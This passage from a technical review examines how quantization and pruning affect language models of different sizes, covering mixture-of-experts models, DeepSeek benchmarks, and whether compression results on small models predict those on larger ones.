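Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison, rounding heads to 4 bits instead of removing them. This time they chose each grid to keep the rounding error small, and rounded however many retrieval heads brought the deficit closest to 0.5 logits. The share that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model (410M) to 91% in the largest (12B), with ups and downs in between. That difference of 36 percentage points compares with 86 points when they removed the heads at the same deficit.

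Two of the six models, the 1.4B and the 2.8B, never lost 0.5 logits at 4 bits, however many retrieval heads the researchers rounded. For these models, the researchers used the number of rounded heads that caused the largest loss, which was 40 for the 1.4B model and 170 for the 2.8B. Ordinary rounding evidently does little damage to this ability in some models, but matching the damage across models largely removes such differences from the results.

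The OPT models showed the same overall trend as Pythia. Under 4-bit rounding, the share of the damage reaching the output rose from 41% at 125M parameters to 98% at 6.7B. When the researchers removed heads instead, the release of suppression again offset less of the deficit in larger models, and at 6.7B the suppression heads slightly increased the loss. Both families date from 2022 and 2023, so the trend may not hold for newer models.

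The pruning results are weaker. Gupta and colleagues switched off half of each model's attention heads, apart from the suppression heads, which they always kept. They searched up to 200,000 random selections for the three that removed the most top-ten retrieval heads. With these "unlucky masks", repair shrank as models grew but stayed positive. With three typical selections, which removed at most five of the top ten, repair was close to zero and showed no clear trend with size.

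A random half of the heads would include all ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so the unlucky masks are a rare worst case. Real pruning methods also try to keep the most important parts. The typical masks are closer to what a developer might encounter by chance, and they don't support the claim that larger models repair less of the damage. One likely reason is that pruning half the heads also removes many of the backups, leaving models of every size less able to repair the damage.

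### Equal damage is not equal compression

The experiments show that larger models usually pass on a greater share of a given loss in this task. They don't measure whether compression hurts larger models more, although the paper's subtitle is "Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale". The researchers chose how many heads to damage at each size to make the models comparable, whereas a developer who quantizes a model rounds all of it.

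The harm was also too small to change many answers. In the experiment with deficits of about 0.8 logits, the 12B model lost 0.58 logits from its usual lead of about 4.3, so it still favoured the right name by a factor of around 40. A loss of the same size could matter in a harder task where the model is less certain, but the paper tests only short name sentences built from 30 templates. It also tests only one model of each size, and its error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

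The researchers also simulated the compression, rounding only the retrieval heads' weights. A real quantizer would round the backup and suppression heads too, which could weaken repair more in small models because they depend on it more. If so, the real difference between sizes would be smaller than the paper reports.

As in the OPT family, every size of Pythia was trained on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens, so the models also differ in training tokens per parameter, with roughly 730 at 410M and 25 at 12B. Copy suppression changed during training in the models that the researchers followed, so a 12B model trained for much longer might have more or less of it.

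### Weaker repair against smaller errors

These results seem to conflict with the Qwen3 measurements by Zhou and colleagues, in which larger models took in less rounding error and amplified it less. Both can be true, because the harm to a model's output depends on two things:

harm = damage × share that reaches the output

The next table combines the shares from the Pythia rounding experiment with invented amounts of damage, to show when each effect wins.

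| Model | Damage (logits, invented) | Share reaching the output | Harm (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 1.0 | 55% | 0.55 |
| 12B, equal damage | 1.0 | 91% | 0.91 |
| 12B, 40% less damage | 0.6 | 91% | 0.55 |
| 12B, 70% less damage | 0.3 | 91% | 0.27 |

With these shares, the larger model loses less quality only if compression does at least 40% less damage inside it than inside the smaller model. With the OPT shares, the damage would have to be about 58% lower.

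Evidence from Pythia itself suggests that damage can fall by more than that. The formula that Ouyang and colleagues fitted to these models implies that, for the same amount of training, 4-bit GPTQ raises the loss on web text about 53% less at 12B than at 410M. If the shares in the table also applied to web text, the internal damage would have to be about 72% lower in the larger model. This estimate is rough, because support for a name and loss on web text are different measures. Still, the formula implies a smaller total increase in loss at 12B, in the same family in which Gupta and colleagues found weaker repair.

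The share of the deficit that reaches the output also varies within a single model. In the 410M model, it was 55% after careful rounding of the retrieval heads, 32% after the deliberately bad rounding of ten heads, and zero when the researchers removed heads worth 0.5 logits. The kind and amount of damage can therefore matter about as much as model size. Repair is also limited, because a model can't release more suppression than it has. A small model that fully repairs light damage might not fully compensate when 2-bit rounding damages most of its heads.

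The two studies also measured different responses in later layers. Zhou and colleagues tracked the total error in a model's internal values, most of which may have no effect on a particular answer. Gupta and colleagues tracked how strongly the model favored one name over another. A large model could therefore dampen rounding noise overall but do little to replace a specific piece of missing information.

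To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to quantize every weight of each Pythia model with the same ordinary method, without equalizing the damage across models. They could then measure how much support the retrieval heads lose and how much the output is harmed. The output measurements would show which model size is harmed more, and the lost support would help show whether smaller errors or stronger repair explains the difference. Harder retrieval tasks, in which losing half a logit is enough to change some answers, would make the test more informative.

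## Compressing mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions of parameters

Most of the evidence so far comes from dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few percent of their weights for each token. These models lose little quality at 4 bits per weight, and even at about 3 bits if their most sensitive parts get more bits. Rounding every expert to 2 bits can leave them no better than guessing, and in the one family tested at two sizes, the larger model did no better than the smaller one.

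### Why total size misleads

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, many separate feed-forward networks, the experts, replace the usual single one. A small router scores the experts for each token, runs the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

layer output = Σ gₖ · fₖ(x)

Here fₖ(x) is the output of expert k. The gate weight gₖ comes from the router's score and is zero for experts that don't run. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token.

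*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and Kimi K2 about 32 billion of its 1 trillion. Moonshot AI's newer *Kimi K3* uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion. A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, but only the weights used for a given token add rounding errors to that token's computation.

Experts take up nearly all the memory in a mixture-of-experts model. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* that experts hold 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Developers can therefore keep the attention layers, router and shared experts at high precision with very little extra memory.

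Researchers disagree about whether experts are easy to quantize. *Any-Rate* (2026) describes them as tolerant of few bits and notes that the gate weight shrinks an expert's rounding error before it reaches the output. But the gate weight shrinks the expert's useful output by the same factor. This justifies giving fewer bits to experts with low gate weights, but it is no reason to expect the whole model to be more robust. *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes mixture-of-experts models as more sensitive than dense ones at low precision. In Mixtral 8×7B, a public model with eight experts per layer, the top expert's average score was 0.41 to 0.48, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the second. Damage to the top expert therefore affects most of the layer's output.

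### Too little calibration text, and the wrong experts

The usual calibration sample has about 262,000 tokens, and every matrix in a dense model processes all of them. Qwen3.5-122B routes each token to 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, so an average expert receives only about 8,200 tokens. In Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896, the average would be about 4,700. Rarely used experts receive even fewer, so methods such as GPTQ estimate their typical inputs poorly.

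The content of the calibration sample matters too. In *GEMQ*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed Mixtral 8×7B's experts to an average of 2.5 bits. When they calibrated on web text alone, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 57.8% to 31.8%. Adding an equal amount of mathematical text raised the score to 42.3%. Adding more web text instead would probably not have raised it as much, because quality in their other tests stopped improving at about the original sample size.

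Rounding can also change which experts run. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, and the three highest scores are 2.00, 1.30 and 1.25. If rounding errors from earlier layers change the last two scores to 1.27 and 1.29, the token goes to a different second expert, and the layer's output can change abruptly. The second-order formula for loss assumes smooth changes, so it is unreliable here.

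When Deng and colleagues rounded Mixtral's experts to an average of 1.5 bits, more than 40% of tokens went to different experts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 3.84 to 9.66. Forcing the compressed model to use the original router scores lowered perplexity only to 9.29, so most of the damage came from the experts. Retraining the routers instead, which make up less than 0.04% of the parameters, lowered it to 7.69. Rounding changes what each expert does, so the original choice of experts is evidently no longer the best one.

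### DeepSeek at 671 billion parameters

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, tested three models of this size: DeepSeek-V3, its update V3-0324 and the reasoning model R1. The original weights use an 8-bit floating-point format, so they measured losses relative to 8 bits, not 16. These weights take up about 670 GB, slightly more than a machine with eight 80 GB chips can hold.

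The standard formats came from llama.cpp, a program for running models on local hardware. Names such as Q3_K_M give only a rough idea of precision, because each format mixes several bit-widths. The team also designed a 3-bit mixture, DQ3_K_M, which uses fewer bits than Q3_K_M for one of the three matrices in most experts and more for the shared experts and much of the attention mechanism. In the first two expert layers, it keeps that matrix at 6 bits, because earlier research had found a few unusually important weights in matrices of this kind.

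The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, and academic knowledge in English and Chinese. On the smaller benchmarks, the team averaged the scores of four or eight answers per question. The table shows the results for V3-0324. The file sizes were measured on R1, which has the same number of parameters.

| Format | Average bits per weight | Size | Average score | Reported drop |
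|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit original | 8 | 670 GB | 76.66 | |
| Q4_K_M | 4.82 | 377 GB | 75.62 | 1.35% |
| Q3_K_M | 3.81 | 298 GB | 75.24 | 1.85% |
| DQ3_K_M | 3.59 | 281 GB | 76.43 | 0.30% |
| Q2_K_L | 2.91 | 228 GB | 65.88 | 14.66% |

The averages in the last row imply a drop of 14.06%, so the reported 14.66% may be a misprint.

The differences between the first four rows are small enough to be mostly noise. Almost half of the drop at Q4_K_M comes from the 30 math problems in AIME 2024, where the score fell from 57.9 to 53.3. Scores on that test varied by three to four points between repeated runs, and a version with 4-bit weights throughout scored 59.2. The results therefore show that the 3-bit mixture is about as good as Q4_K_M, but not that it is better.

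The damage at Q2_K_L is far too large to be noise. The AIME score fell to 31.3, and the score on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, fell from 89.6 to 73.6. MMLU, the English knowledge test, fell by only 3.5 points, so a developer who tested only MMLU would have missed most of the loss.

How a format distributes its bits across a model's weights can matter more than the average number of bits per weight. A version of R1 from the company Unsloth averaged 2.70 bits per weight and lost 0.94% of its score, while the Q3_K_M version used 3.81 bits and lost 1.80%.

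### A dense model in the same tests

Zhao and colleagues also quantized a 32-billion-parameter dense Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The drops they report aren't directly comparable across models, because they used a plain average for V3-0324 and a weighted average for the others. The weighted average gives more influence to the large knowledge tests, and the next table uses it for every model.

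| Model | Drop at Q4_K_M | Drop at Q3_K_M |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | none | 0.52% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, 671B | 0.82% | 1.41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 0.68% | 1.80% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | none | 0.68% |

Two of the three large models lost more than the small one, although they have 21 times as many parameters. The number of weights used per token is much closer, at 37 billion for the large models and 32 billion for the small one. We would expect similar losses if active parameters mattered more than total parameters, but these four models can't establish that.

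The comparison is loose. The large models started from 8 bits and the Qwen model from 16. The team took the large models' original scores from online services, whose software may differ from the program that ran the compressed copies. One service's copy of V3 scored 52.2 on the science test, but DeepSeek had reported 59.1. The models also differ in architecture and training, and all the gaps are about one percent. These results support the modest conclusion that 4-bit weights do little harm at 671 billion parameters. Tests of the dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model also found little harm at 4 bits.

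### Uniform 2-bit rounding

Q2_K_L avoids a complete collapse partly because it stores some weights with more than 2 bits. Liu and colleagues used GPTQ to uniformly round the weights to 2 bits and measured average accuracy on commonsense and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Total parameters | Original accuracy | Accuracy at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16B | 59.63% | 38.50% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47B | 70.03% | 34.41% |
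| Mixtral 8×22B | 141B | 72.62% | 37.10% |

Guessing would score about 35% on these tests, so the accuracy of both Mixtral models fell almost to chance. Tripling the size did not help, just as it made no clear difference among the dense Qwen3 models at 2 bits.

The collapse isn't inevitable at 2 bits, however. Deng and colleagues also gave every expert in Mixtral 8×7B 2 bits, but kept attention at 4 bits and used groups of 128 weights. Their version scored 55.7% on a similar set of seven tests, which is a heavy loss from 71.0% but still well above guessing.

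### Giving some experts more bits

Mixed-precision methods spend a fixed storage budget unevenly across experts. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expert Rankings*, propose one called NatScale, which works in three steps:

1. It runs the original model on sample text and measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in each expert's output.
2. It rounds each expert's three matrices in many combinations of formats and measures the error in the expert's output.
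3. It multiplies each error by the expert's sensitivity and by a factor based on its weights. It then chooses the combinations with the lowest total that fit the budget.

The result depends on both the order of the sensitivities and how far apart they are. Suppose two experts share 4 bits per pair of weights, and each has an error of 16 at 1 bit, 4 at 2 bits and 1 at 3 bits. The table shows the total quality loss for two sets of sensitivities.

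| Bits for the two experts | Cost with sensitivities 2 and 1 | Cost with sensitivities 100 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2×4 + 1×4 = 12 | 100×4 + 1×4 = 404 |
| 3 and 1 | 2×1 + 1×16 = 18 | 100×1 + 1×16 = 116 |

The first expert is more sensitive in both cases, but it should get the extra bit only in the second. Raw sensitivity scores can be much more spread out in one model than in another, so NatScale raises them to a power that gives every model the same overall spread without changing the ranking.

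Xie and colleagues compared NatScale with five other allocation rules on models of 35, 125 and 284 billion parameters. They measured how often the compressed model's most likely next token matched the original's.

| Model | NatScale, 2 bits | NatScale, 3 bits | Worst rule, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 83.0% | 90.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125B | 80.2% | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284B | 72.2% | 86.2% | 58.4% |

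Agreement was lower in the larger models, the opposite of the usual result for dense models. Size may not be the cause, because the models also differ in architecture, training and original format. For example, the experts in DeepSeek-V4-Flash already had 4-bit weights. Coarser rounding undoes much of the benefit of low-precision training, so this model may have been harder to compress well regardless of its size.

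The choice of rule mattered more in the larger models, and the rules' rankings changed with model size. GEMQ's allocation rule came second at 35B with 2 bits, second to last at 125B and third at 284B. Xie and colleagues tested the rule without GEMQ's other steps, such as router retraining.

These differences were small on easy tests. At 2.5 bits, the 125B model scored between 92% and 94% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with all six rules. On the harder 2025 AIME problems, its scores ranged from 16% to 68% depending on the rule.

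Researchers also disagree about which experts need the most bits. Some earlier methods gave more bits to the most frequently used experts. In *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue for giving more to experts that learn rare but important features. These experts produce weaker outputs, so rounding errors distort them more easily. In a simplified two-layer model, they proved that the other experts can use log₂((1 − α)/α) fewer bits, where α is the share of the data that contains the rare feature. If α is 10%, the saving is about 3 bits. Mixtral was about as accurate under their rule as under existing ones, and the rule needed almost no computation to assign the bits. The two rules are nearly opposite but perform similarly, which suggests that neither measures an expert's importance very well.

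### Removing experts

Developers can also delete whole experts. The router then sends their tokens to the experts with the next highest router scores. *REAP the Experts* (2025) introduced REAP, which multiplies the size of each expert's output by its gate weight, averages the result over the tokens that use that expert, and deletes the experts with the lowest averages.

Tseng and colleagues' method, HOPE, also accounts for which experts are used together. Suppose experts A and B always run on the same tokens and each contributes 1 to the output, while C runs on the other tokens and contributes 1.2. REAP would delete A and B, which have the lowest scores. The tokens that use them would lose a contribution of up to 2, or 4 when squared. Deleting A and C would make the squared loss 1 for the tokens that use A and 1.44 for those that use C. HOPE minimizes the average squared loss, so it would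 delete A and C.

Tseng and colleagues deleted 10 to 50% of the experts in three models with up to 122 billion parameters, comparing two methods of choosing which experts to delete, HOPE and REAP. HOPE's advantage was largest at the highest pruning rates. With half the experts deleted, it beat REAP in every comparison on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, by 2.8% on average and 6.1% at most. The two methods were closer on simple recall of facts. These comparisons help in choosing a method, but they don't measure how much of the original model's quality survives.

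The calibration text also has a strong influence here, because an expert that it rarely activates can look dispensable. The team calibrated on programming data, and some pruned models slightly outscored the originals, perhaps because deleting experts had specialized them. The same models might do worse on subjects that the calibration text didn't cover.

Expert removal also saves less memory than 4-bit quantization. Deleting half the experts shrinks Qwen3.5-122B from about 240 GB to 125 GB, while storing all of its weights at 4 bits would take about 61 GB. The two methods can be combined, so removal is most useful to someone who has already quantized a model and still needs it to be smaller.

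### Models released with 4-bit weights

Some developers now train large models to work with 4-bit weights before releasing them. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a recipe that rounds only the weights of the routed experts, the ones the router chooses between, as OpenAI did in its open gpt-oss models in 2025. These weights use MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which each block of 32 weights shares a scale. All other weights and the activations stay at 16 bits.

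The rounding starts during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers after its main training. It continues through reinforcement learning, when the model learns from its own graded attempts. Generating those attempts uses more computing resources than any other part of reinforcement learning, and 4-bit weights reduce the resources needed. Simulating the same rounding during weight updates keeps the model being trained close to the compressed copy that generates the attempts.

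Moonshot has used 4-bit weights in several generations of its Kimi models. K2.5, which followed K2 Thinking, stores its experts as 4-bit integers in groups of 32 and its other layers at 16 bits, according to *Kimi K2.5 MTP*, which describes a modified version of the model. The 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 uses MXFP4 weights and also rounds activations to the 8-bit format MXFP8. Its quantization-aware training began at supervised fine-tuning, according to Moonshot AI's launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026).

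K3 shows that a model with 4-bit weights can come close to the best closed models. It scored 93.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the highest score on the page was 94.1%. But the page compares K3 only with other companies' models, not with a higher-precision version, so we don't know how much rounding reduced its quality. Measuring that would require putting a second copy of K3 through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without rounding, which would be expensive at this size.

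Outside researchers can't test the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the way DeepSeek was tested, because the weights are private. Any measurements of how compression affects those models would have to come from the companies.

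## Whether results on small models predict results on large ones

Results on small models don't reliably predict how a much larger model will respond to compression. In one direct test, formulas that included model size predicted the damage to a 6.9-billion-parameter model less accurately than a simple curve that ignored size. A method that does well at 8 billion parameters can do badly at 70 billion, although the clearest cases all involve one model, Llama 3 70B.

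### Predictions for a 6.9-billion-parameter model

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, fitted formulas to small Pythia models and then tested them on larger ones. They first compressed models of 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, and measured how much the loss increased on correct solutions to mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that require combining several facts. They fixed their predictions for each new model before measuring it.

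Their formula for removing a share s of the weights, smallest first, is:

loss increase = A × (s / 0.3)^γ

A depends on the model's parameter count, training tokens and loss before compression. For mathematics, γ is 3.75, so removing twice as many weights makes the increase in loss about 13 times as large. The alternative was a median curve, which predicts that every new model's loss will rise by the small models' median increase at the same sparsity.

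Within the original range of sizes, the formula was more accurate than the median curve. Fitted to 18 measurements, it erred by 0.07 nats on mathematics and 0.10 on code for new Pythia copies, while the median curve erred by 0.15 and 0.21. At larger sizes, the median curve was more accurate. The first two rows of the table show the errors for one 6.9B copy; the regression there uses the same three inputs as the formula. The other rows are for OLMo 2, a different public model family, at 1B and 7B.

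| Pruning prediction | Error on mathematics (nats) | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, regression using size | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 6.9B, median curve | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 2, formula with Pythia constants | 0.72 | 1.88 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2, assuming no damage at all | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 2, formula refitted to 12 measurements | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

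At 2.8B, the median curve was also three to seven times as accurate as the formulas that used size. This is probably because three sizes are too few to estimate the effect of size precisely, so a small error in the slope becomes a large one when the formula is extended to models five times as large. The median curve's success doesn't mean that size has no effect, and the evidence for it at large sizes is limited, since Cheng and colleagues tested only two saved copies at 6.9B.

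The constants were even less accurate when applied to another model family. On OLMo 2, predictions from the Pythia constants were much further off than simply assuming that pruning did no damage. Refitting the same formula to 12 new measurements was enough to make it accurate. Cheng and colleagues found the same problem when they pruned with Wanda instead. Predictions using constants from the first pruning method were off by 0.19 to 0.27 nats, several times the actual damage. The general shape of the curve carried over, but its height had to be measured on the new family or method.

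### Public models at 4 bits

Cheng and colleagues also rounded the weights of 14 public models to 4 bits. They used round-to-nearest with one scale for each output channel, which is much coarser than GPTQ with small groups.

| Family | Increase in mathematics loss at 4 bits (nats) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.56 (0.6B), 0.40 (1.7B), 0.13 (4B), 0.28 (8B), 0.09 (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 1.99 (270M), 0.95 (1B), 0.72 (4B), 0.40 (12B), 0.33 (27B) |
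| OLMo 3 | 0.16 (7B), 0.04 (32B) |
| Gemma 4 | 0.94 (31B) |
| Muse | 1.58 (30B) |

The quality loss from compression mostly shrinks as models in a family grow, but it varies far more between families. Among the four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, the losses differ by a factor of 40, and Muse 30B lost more than Gemma 3 1B. A small model from the same family is therefore usually a better guide to a large model's loss than a similarly large model from another family.

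At 3 bits, even the trend within families disappeared. Twelve of the 14 models collapsed, and Qwen3 8B lost more on mathematics than Qwen3 0.6B. But Zhou and colleagues found that with 3-bit GPTQ, retention in the same family rose steadily with size, from 31% at 0.6B to 88% at 14B. The benefit of size at a given bit-width can be large or absent, depending on the quantizer.

Pruning gave the clearest example of a trend in smaller models that did not hold in a larger one. With 30% of the weights removed, Gemma 3's mathematics loss rose by 3.49 nats at 270M, 1.31 at 1B, 0.83 at 4B and 0.68 at 12B, but by 4.04 at 27B. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted an increase of less than 0.7 at 27B. The pruning method was crude, and Wanda did far less damage to Gemma 3 4B, so the reversal may not occur with better methods.

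### Checking a formula against Llama 3

Llama 3 offers a severe test of the formula that Ouyang and colleagues fitted to Pythia models. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, 73 times as many as any Pythia copy in the fit, and the largest version has 405 billion parameters instead of 12 billion. For the 8B model at 4 bits, the formula gives:

0.017 × (15 × 10^12)^0.5251 / ((8 × 10^9)^0.2261 × 4^5.4967) = 0.40 nats

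The second row below uses the training thresholds that Ouyang and colleagues list for 4 bits alone. The measured increases come from perplexities in *any4* (2025), which gives results for GPTQ, and *QTIP* (2024), which introduces a more elaborate method of the same name. QTIP rotates the weights and then rounds them in sequences of 256.

| Loss increase at 4 bits (nats) | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
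| Predicted, combined formula | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Predicted, 4-bit thresholds | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Measured, GPTQ on Llama 3, Wikipedia text | 0.06 | 0.13 | |
| Measured, QTIP on Llama 3.1 Instruct, Wikipedia text | 0.017 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Measured, QTIP on Llama 3, web text | 0.014 | 0.009 | |

Every measured increase is smaller than predicted, and the gap is widest at 8B. At that size, the formula predicts more than six times the measured increase even for GPTQ, the method used for the fit. The GPTQ figures are approximate because *any4* rounds perplexities to one decimal place. At 405B, the starting point was Meta's partly 8-bit version rather than the 16-bit original.

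The effect of size depends on the test text. On Wikipedia articles, the 70B model lost more than the 8B model, the opposite of the prediction. The larger model has probably memorised more of Wikipedia, where its perplexity before compression was 2.59, compared with 5.78 on web text. On web text, which Ouyang and colleagues used for their fit, the 70B model lost 38% less than the 8B model, close to the 39% the formula predicts. At 3 bits it lost 35% less. So the formula's size effect looks roughly right between 8B and 70B, but the losses it predicts for QTIP are almost 30 times too high.

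Training is the most likely source of most of that error. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that a falling learning rate causes the effect that the formula links to extra text. Going from 206 billion to 15 trillion tokens multiplies the formula's prediction by 9.5. Without that factor, it would predict loss increases of 0.04 nats at 8B and 0.03 at 70B, about three times those measured on web text. The use of QTIP, a better method than GPTQ, could account for much of the rest, since its loss increases on Wikipedia text were less than half as large. This explanation fits the measurements, but they cover only two model sizes, which is too few to confirm it.

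Group size may also matter, but the formula has no term for it. In Cheng and colleagues' Pythia tests, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by about 0.06 nats with small groups, compared with 0.24 nats with one scale per channel.

Ouyang and colleagues checked their formula on Llama and Qwen models, but only after refitting its constants to those models. The check therefore supports the form of the formula, but it doesn't show that the constants fitted to Pythia work for other model families.

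### When the best method changes

Tests on a small model might still identify which method to choose for a large one, even if they can't predict how much quality the large model will lose. This seems to work between 8B and 14B. Zhou and colleagues compared plain rounding, AWQ, GPTQ and SpQR (which keeps a small share of the weights at higher precision) at 3 bits, and the four methods ranked in the same order in Qwen3 8B and 14B. The gap between the best and worst methods fell from 53 points of retention at 8B to 31 at 14B, mainly because plain rounding did much better in the larger model. In Llama 2, the gap fell from 29 points at 7B to 16 at 13B.

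A method's advantage can also become too small to matter in larger models. On chat and programming tasks, Kurtić and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ beat AWQ by 2.9 points at 8B but only 0.8 at 70B. *BitShare* (2026) introduces a method in which less important weights share a bit, and compares it with SliM-LLM, which gives different numbers of bits to different groups of weights. To match SliM-LLM's 3-bit perplexity, the new method needed 14.7% less storage in Llama 2 7B, 1.9% less in Llama 2 70B, and 1.7% more in Llama 3 70B.

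Of three methods compared at 2 bits, the one that did worst on the 8B model did best on the 70B model. The table gives the perplexities that *BitShare* reports on Wikipedia text. GPTAQ is a version of GPTQ that also corrects for errors from earlier layers.

| Weights | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.75 | 2.85 |
| 2 bits, GPTAQ | 18.8 | 14.6 |
| 2 bits, GPTQ with clipping | 21.2 | 45.1 |
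| 2 bits, SliM-LLM | 44.4 | 13.0 |

A team that dropped SliM-LLM after the 8B test would have discarded the best of these three methods for the 70B model. *any4* reports a similar reversal between GPTQ and QuIP, an earlier rotation method. QuIP had the lower perplexity at 8B (85 against about 210), but GPTQ was slightly better at 70B (11.9 against 13.0). The two papers disagree widely on 2-bit GPTQ, though, giving perplexities of 45.1 and 11.9 for the same 70B model. When a model is close to collapse, differences in set-up can evidently affect perplexity as much as the choice of method does.

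The results at 4 bits are more worrying, because developers expect little loss of quality there. *QTIP* compares its method with QuIP#, which rounds weights eight at a time. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

| Model | 16 bits | QuIP#, 4 bits | QTIP, 4 bits | QuIP#, 3 bits | QTIP, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 70.9% | 72.4% |
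| Llama 3 70B | 79.1% | 67.1% | 77.5% | 57.7% | 73.8% |

At 4 bits, both methods seem harmless on the 8B model, but QuIP# lowered the 70B model's accuracy by 12 points, leaving it less accurate than the 8B model. QuIP# raised the loss on web text by 0.03 nats at both sizes, so the loss did not predict the 70B model's drop in accuracy.

Results on smaller models also failed to predict results on a larger one when activations were rounded. In *MARR*, Su, Luo and Jin (2026) adjusted the strength of the correction for earlier errors separately for each part of a model. With 4-bit activations and 4-bit or 2-bit weights, this lowered perplexity in every test on models of 7B to 13B, by as much as 20%. On Llama 3 70B, however, plain GPTAQ was better at both settings, and the adjusted versions did particularly badly with 2-bit weights.

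All these failures involve Llama 3 70B, so they show that a ranking can change but not how often. In *BitShare*'s 2-bit tests on Llama 2, GPTQ with clipping beat SliM-LLM at 7B, 13B and 70B. *QTIP* also found almost no loss at 4 bits in the later Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The best evidence for larger models comes from Xie and colleagues' tests of mixture-of-experts models, in which the ranking of rules for allocating bits changed between 35B, 125B and 284B.

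The compression method can also change the conclusion about size. GPTQ left every Qwen3 model close to chance at 2 bits. With QTIP at 2 bits, Llama 3.1 Instruct's average accuracy on four tests fell by 3.2 points at 8B, 1.9 at 70B and 1.1 at 405B. Larger models can therefore still lose less accuracy than smaller ones at 2 bits if the rounding is good enough.

### Why a recipe tested at 8B may not carry over

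Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to about 1,900 per parameter at 8B, 210 at 70B and 37 at 405B. If training on more tokens per parameter makes a model harder to compress without losing quality, a method that preserves the 8B model's quality may include steps that the 405B model doesn't need. This effect is still a conjecture at this scale, because the supporting experiments used much smaller models and the learning rate may explain part of their results.

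Developers can also finish training differently at different sizes. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues point out that the released 7B, 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models are averages of several copies, while the 1B model comes from a single run. They showed that averaging reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, so comparing the 1B model with the larger ones does not isolate the effect of size.

It is well established that models fail suddenly when pruned or rounded past a threshold, but nobody has shown how to predict that threshold for a larger model. *BitShare* measured how few bits per weight a model can have before its perplexity doubles. In Llama 2, the limit fell from 2.02 bits at 7B to 1.61 at 70B, so the larger model tolerated more compression. In Llama 3, it rose from 2.30 bits at 8B to 2.91 at 70B. Compressing Llama 3 to 2.5 bits per weight would therefore have more than doubled perplexity at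 70B but not at 8B. In an older example, rounding activations to 8 bits failed in OPT models from 6.7B upwards.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that one internal measure might locate the threshold at which pruning makes an ability collapse. They tracked what share of the weights most important to an ability remained prominent after pruning. The ability collapsed when that share fell below about 4 to 10% in Gemma models and 13 to 23% in Qwen models, whatever the model's size. The evidence so far comes from three models, but if the pattern held more widely, a small model could help locate the threshold for a larger one in the same family.

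Differences between model families are also well documented, but their causes are not. *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization* (2024) reports that a simple 8-bit method for weights and activations damaged Llama 3 70B but had little effect on Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 70B, Qwen2 72B or a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model. Neither size nor membership in the Llama 3 family predicts this pattern. The paper looks for the cause in the distribution of the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that family mattered more than size near 30B, but did not measure which design or training features were responsible.

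Kurtić and colleagues found that the calibration text needed for their 8-bit integer recipe can change with model size. Random tokens were good enough at 8B, but the larger models needed real, high-quality text. A team that tuned only the 8B model could wrongly conclude that the choice of text didn't matter for larger models either. The finding covers one recipe and one model family. Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to calibrate because each expert receives only a small part of the calibration text.

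Repairs that depend on retraining may be infeasible for large models, because retraining on a fixed amount of text takes about 50 times as much computation at 405B as at 8B. Larger models might need less retraining to recover, but that is a conjecture. Methods without retraining also vary widely in running time. On a 70B model, GPTQ with clipping took less than two hours on one chip in *BitShare*'s tests, while SliM-LLM's search for the best allocation of bits took 43 to 51 hours.

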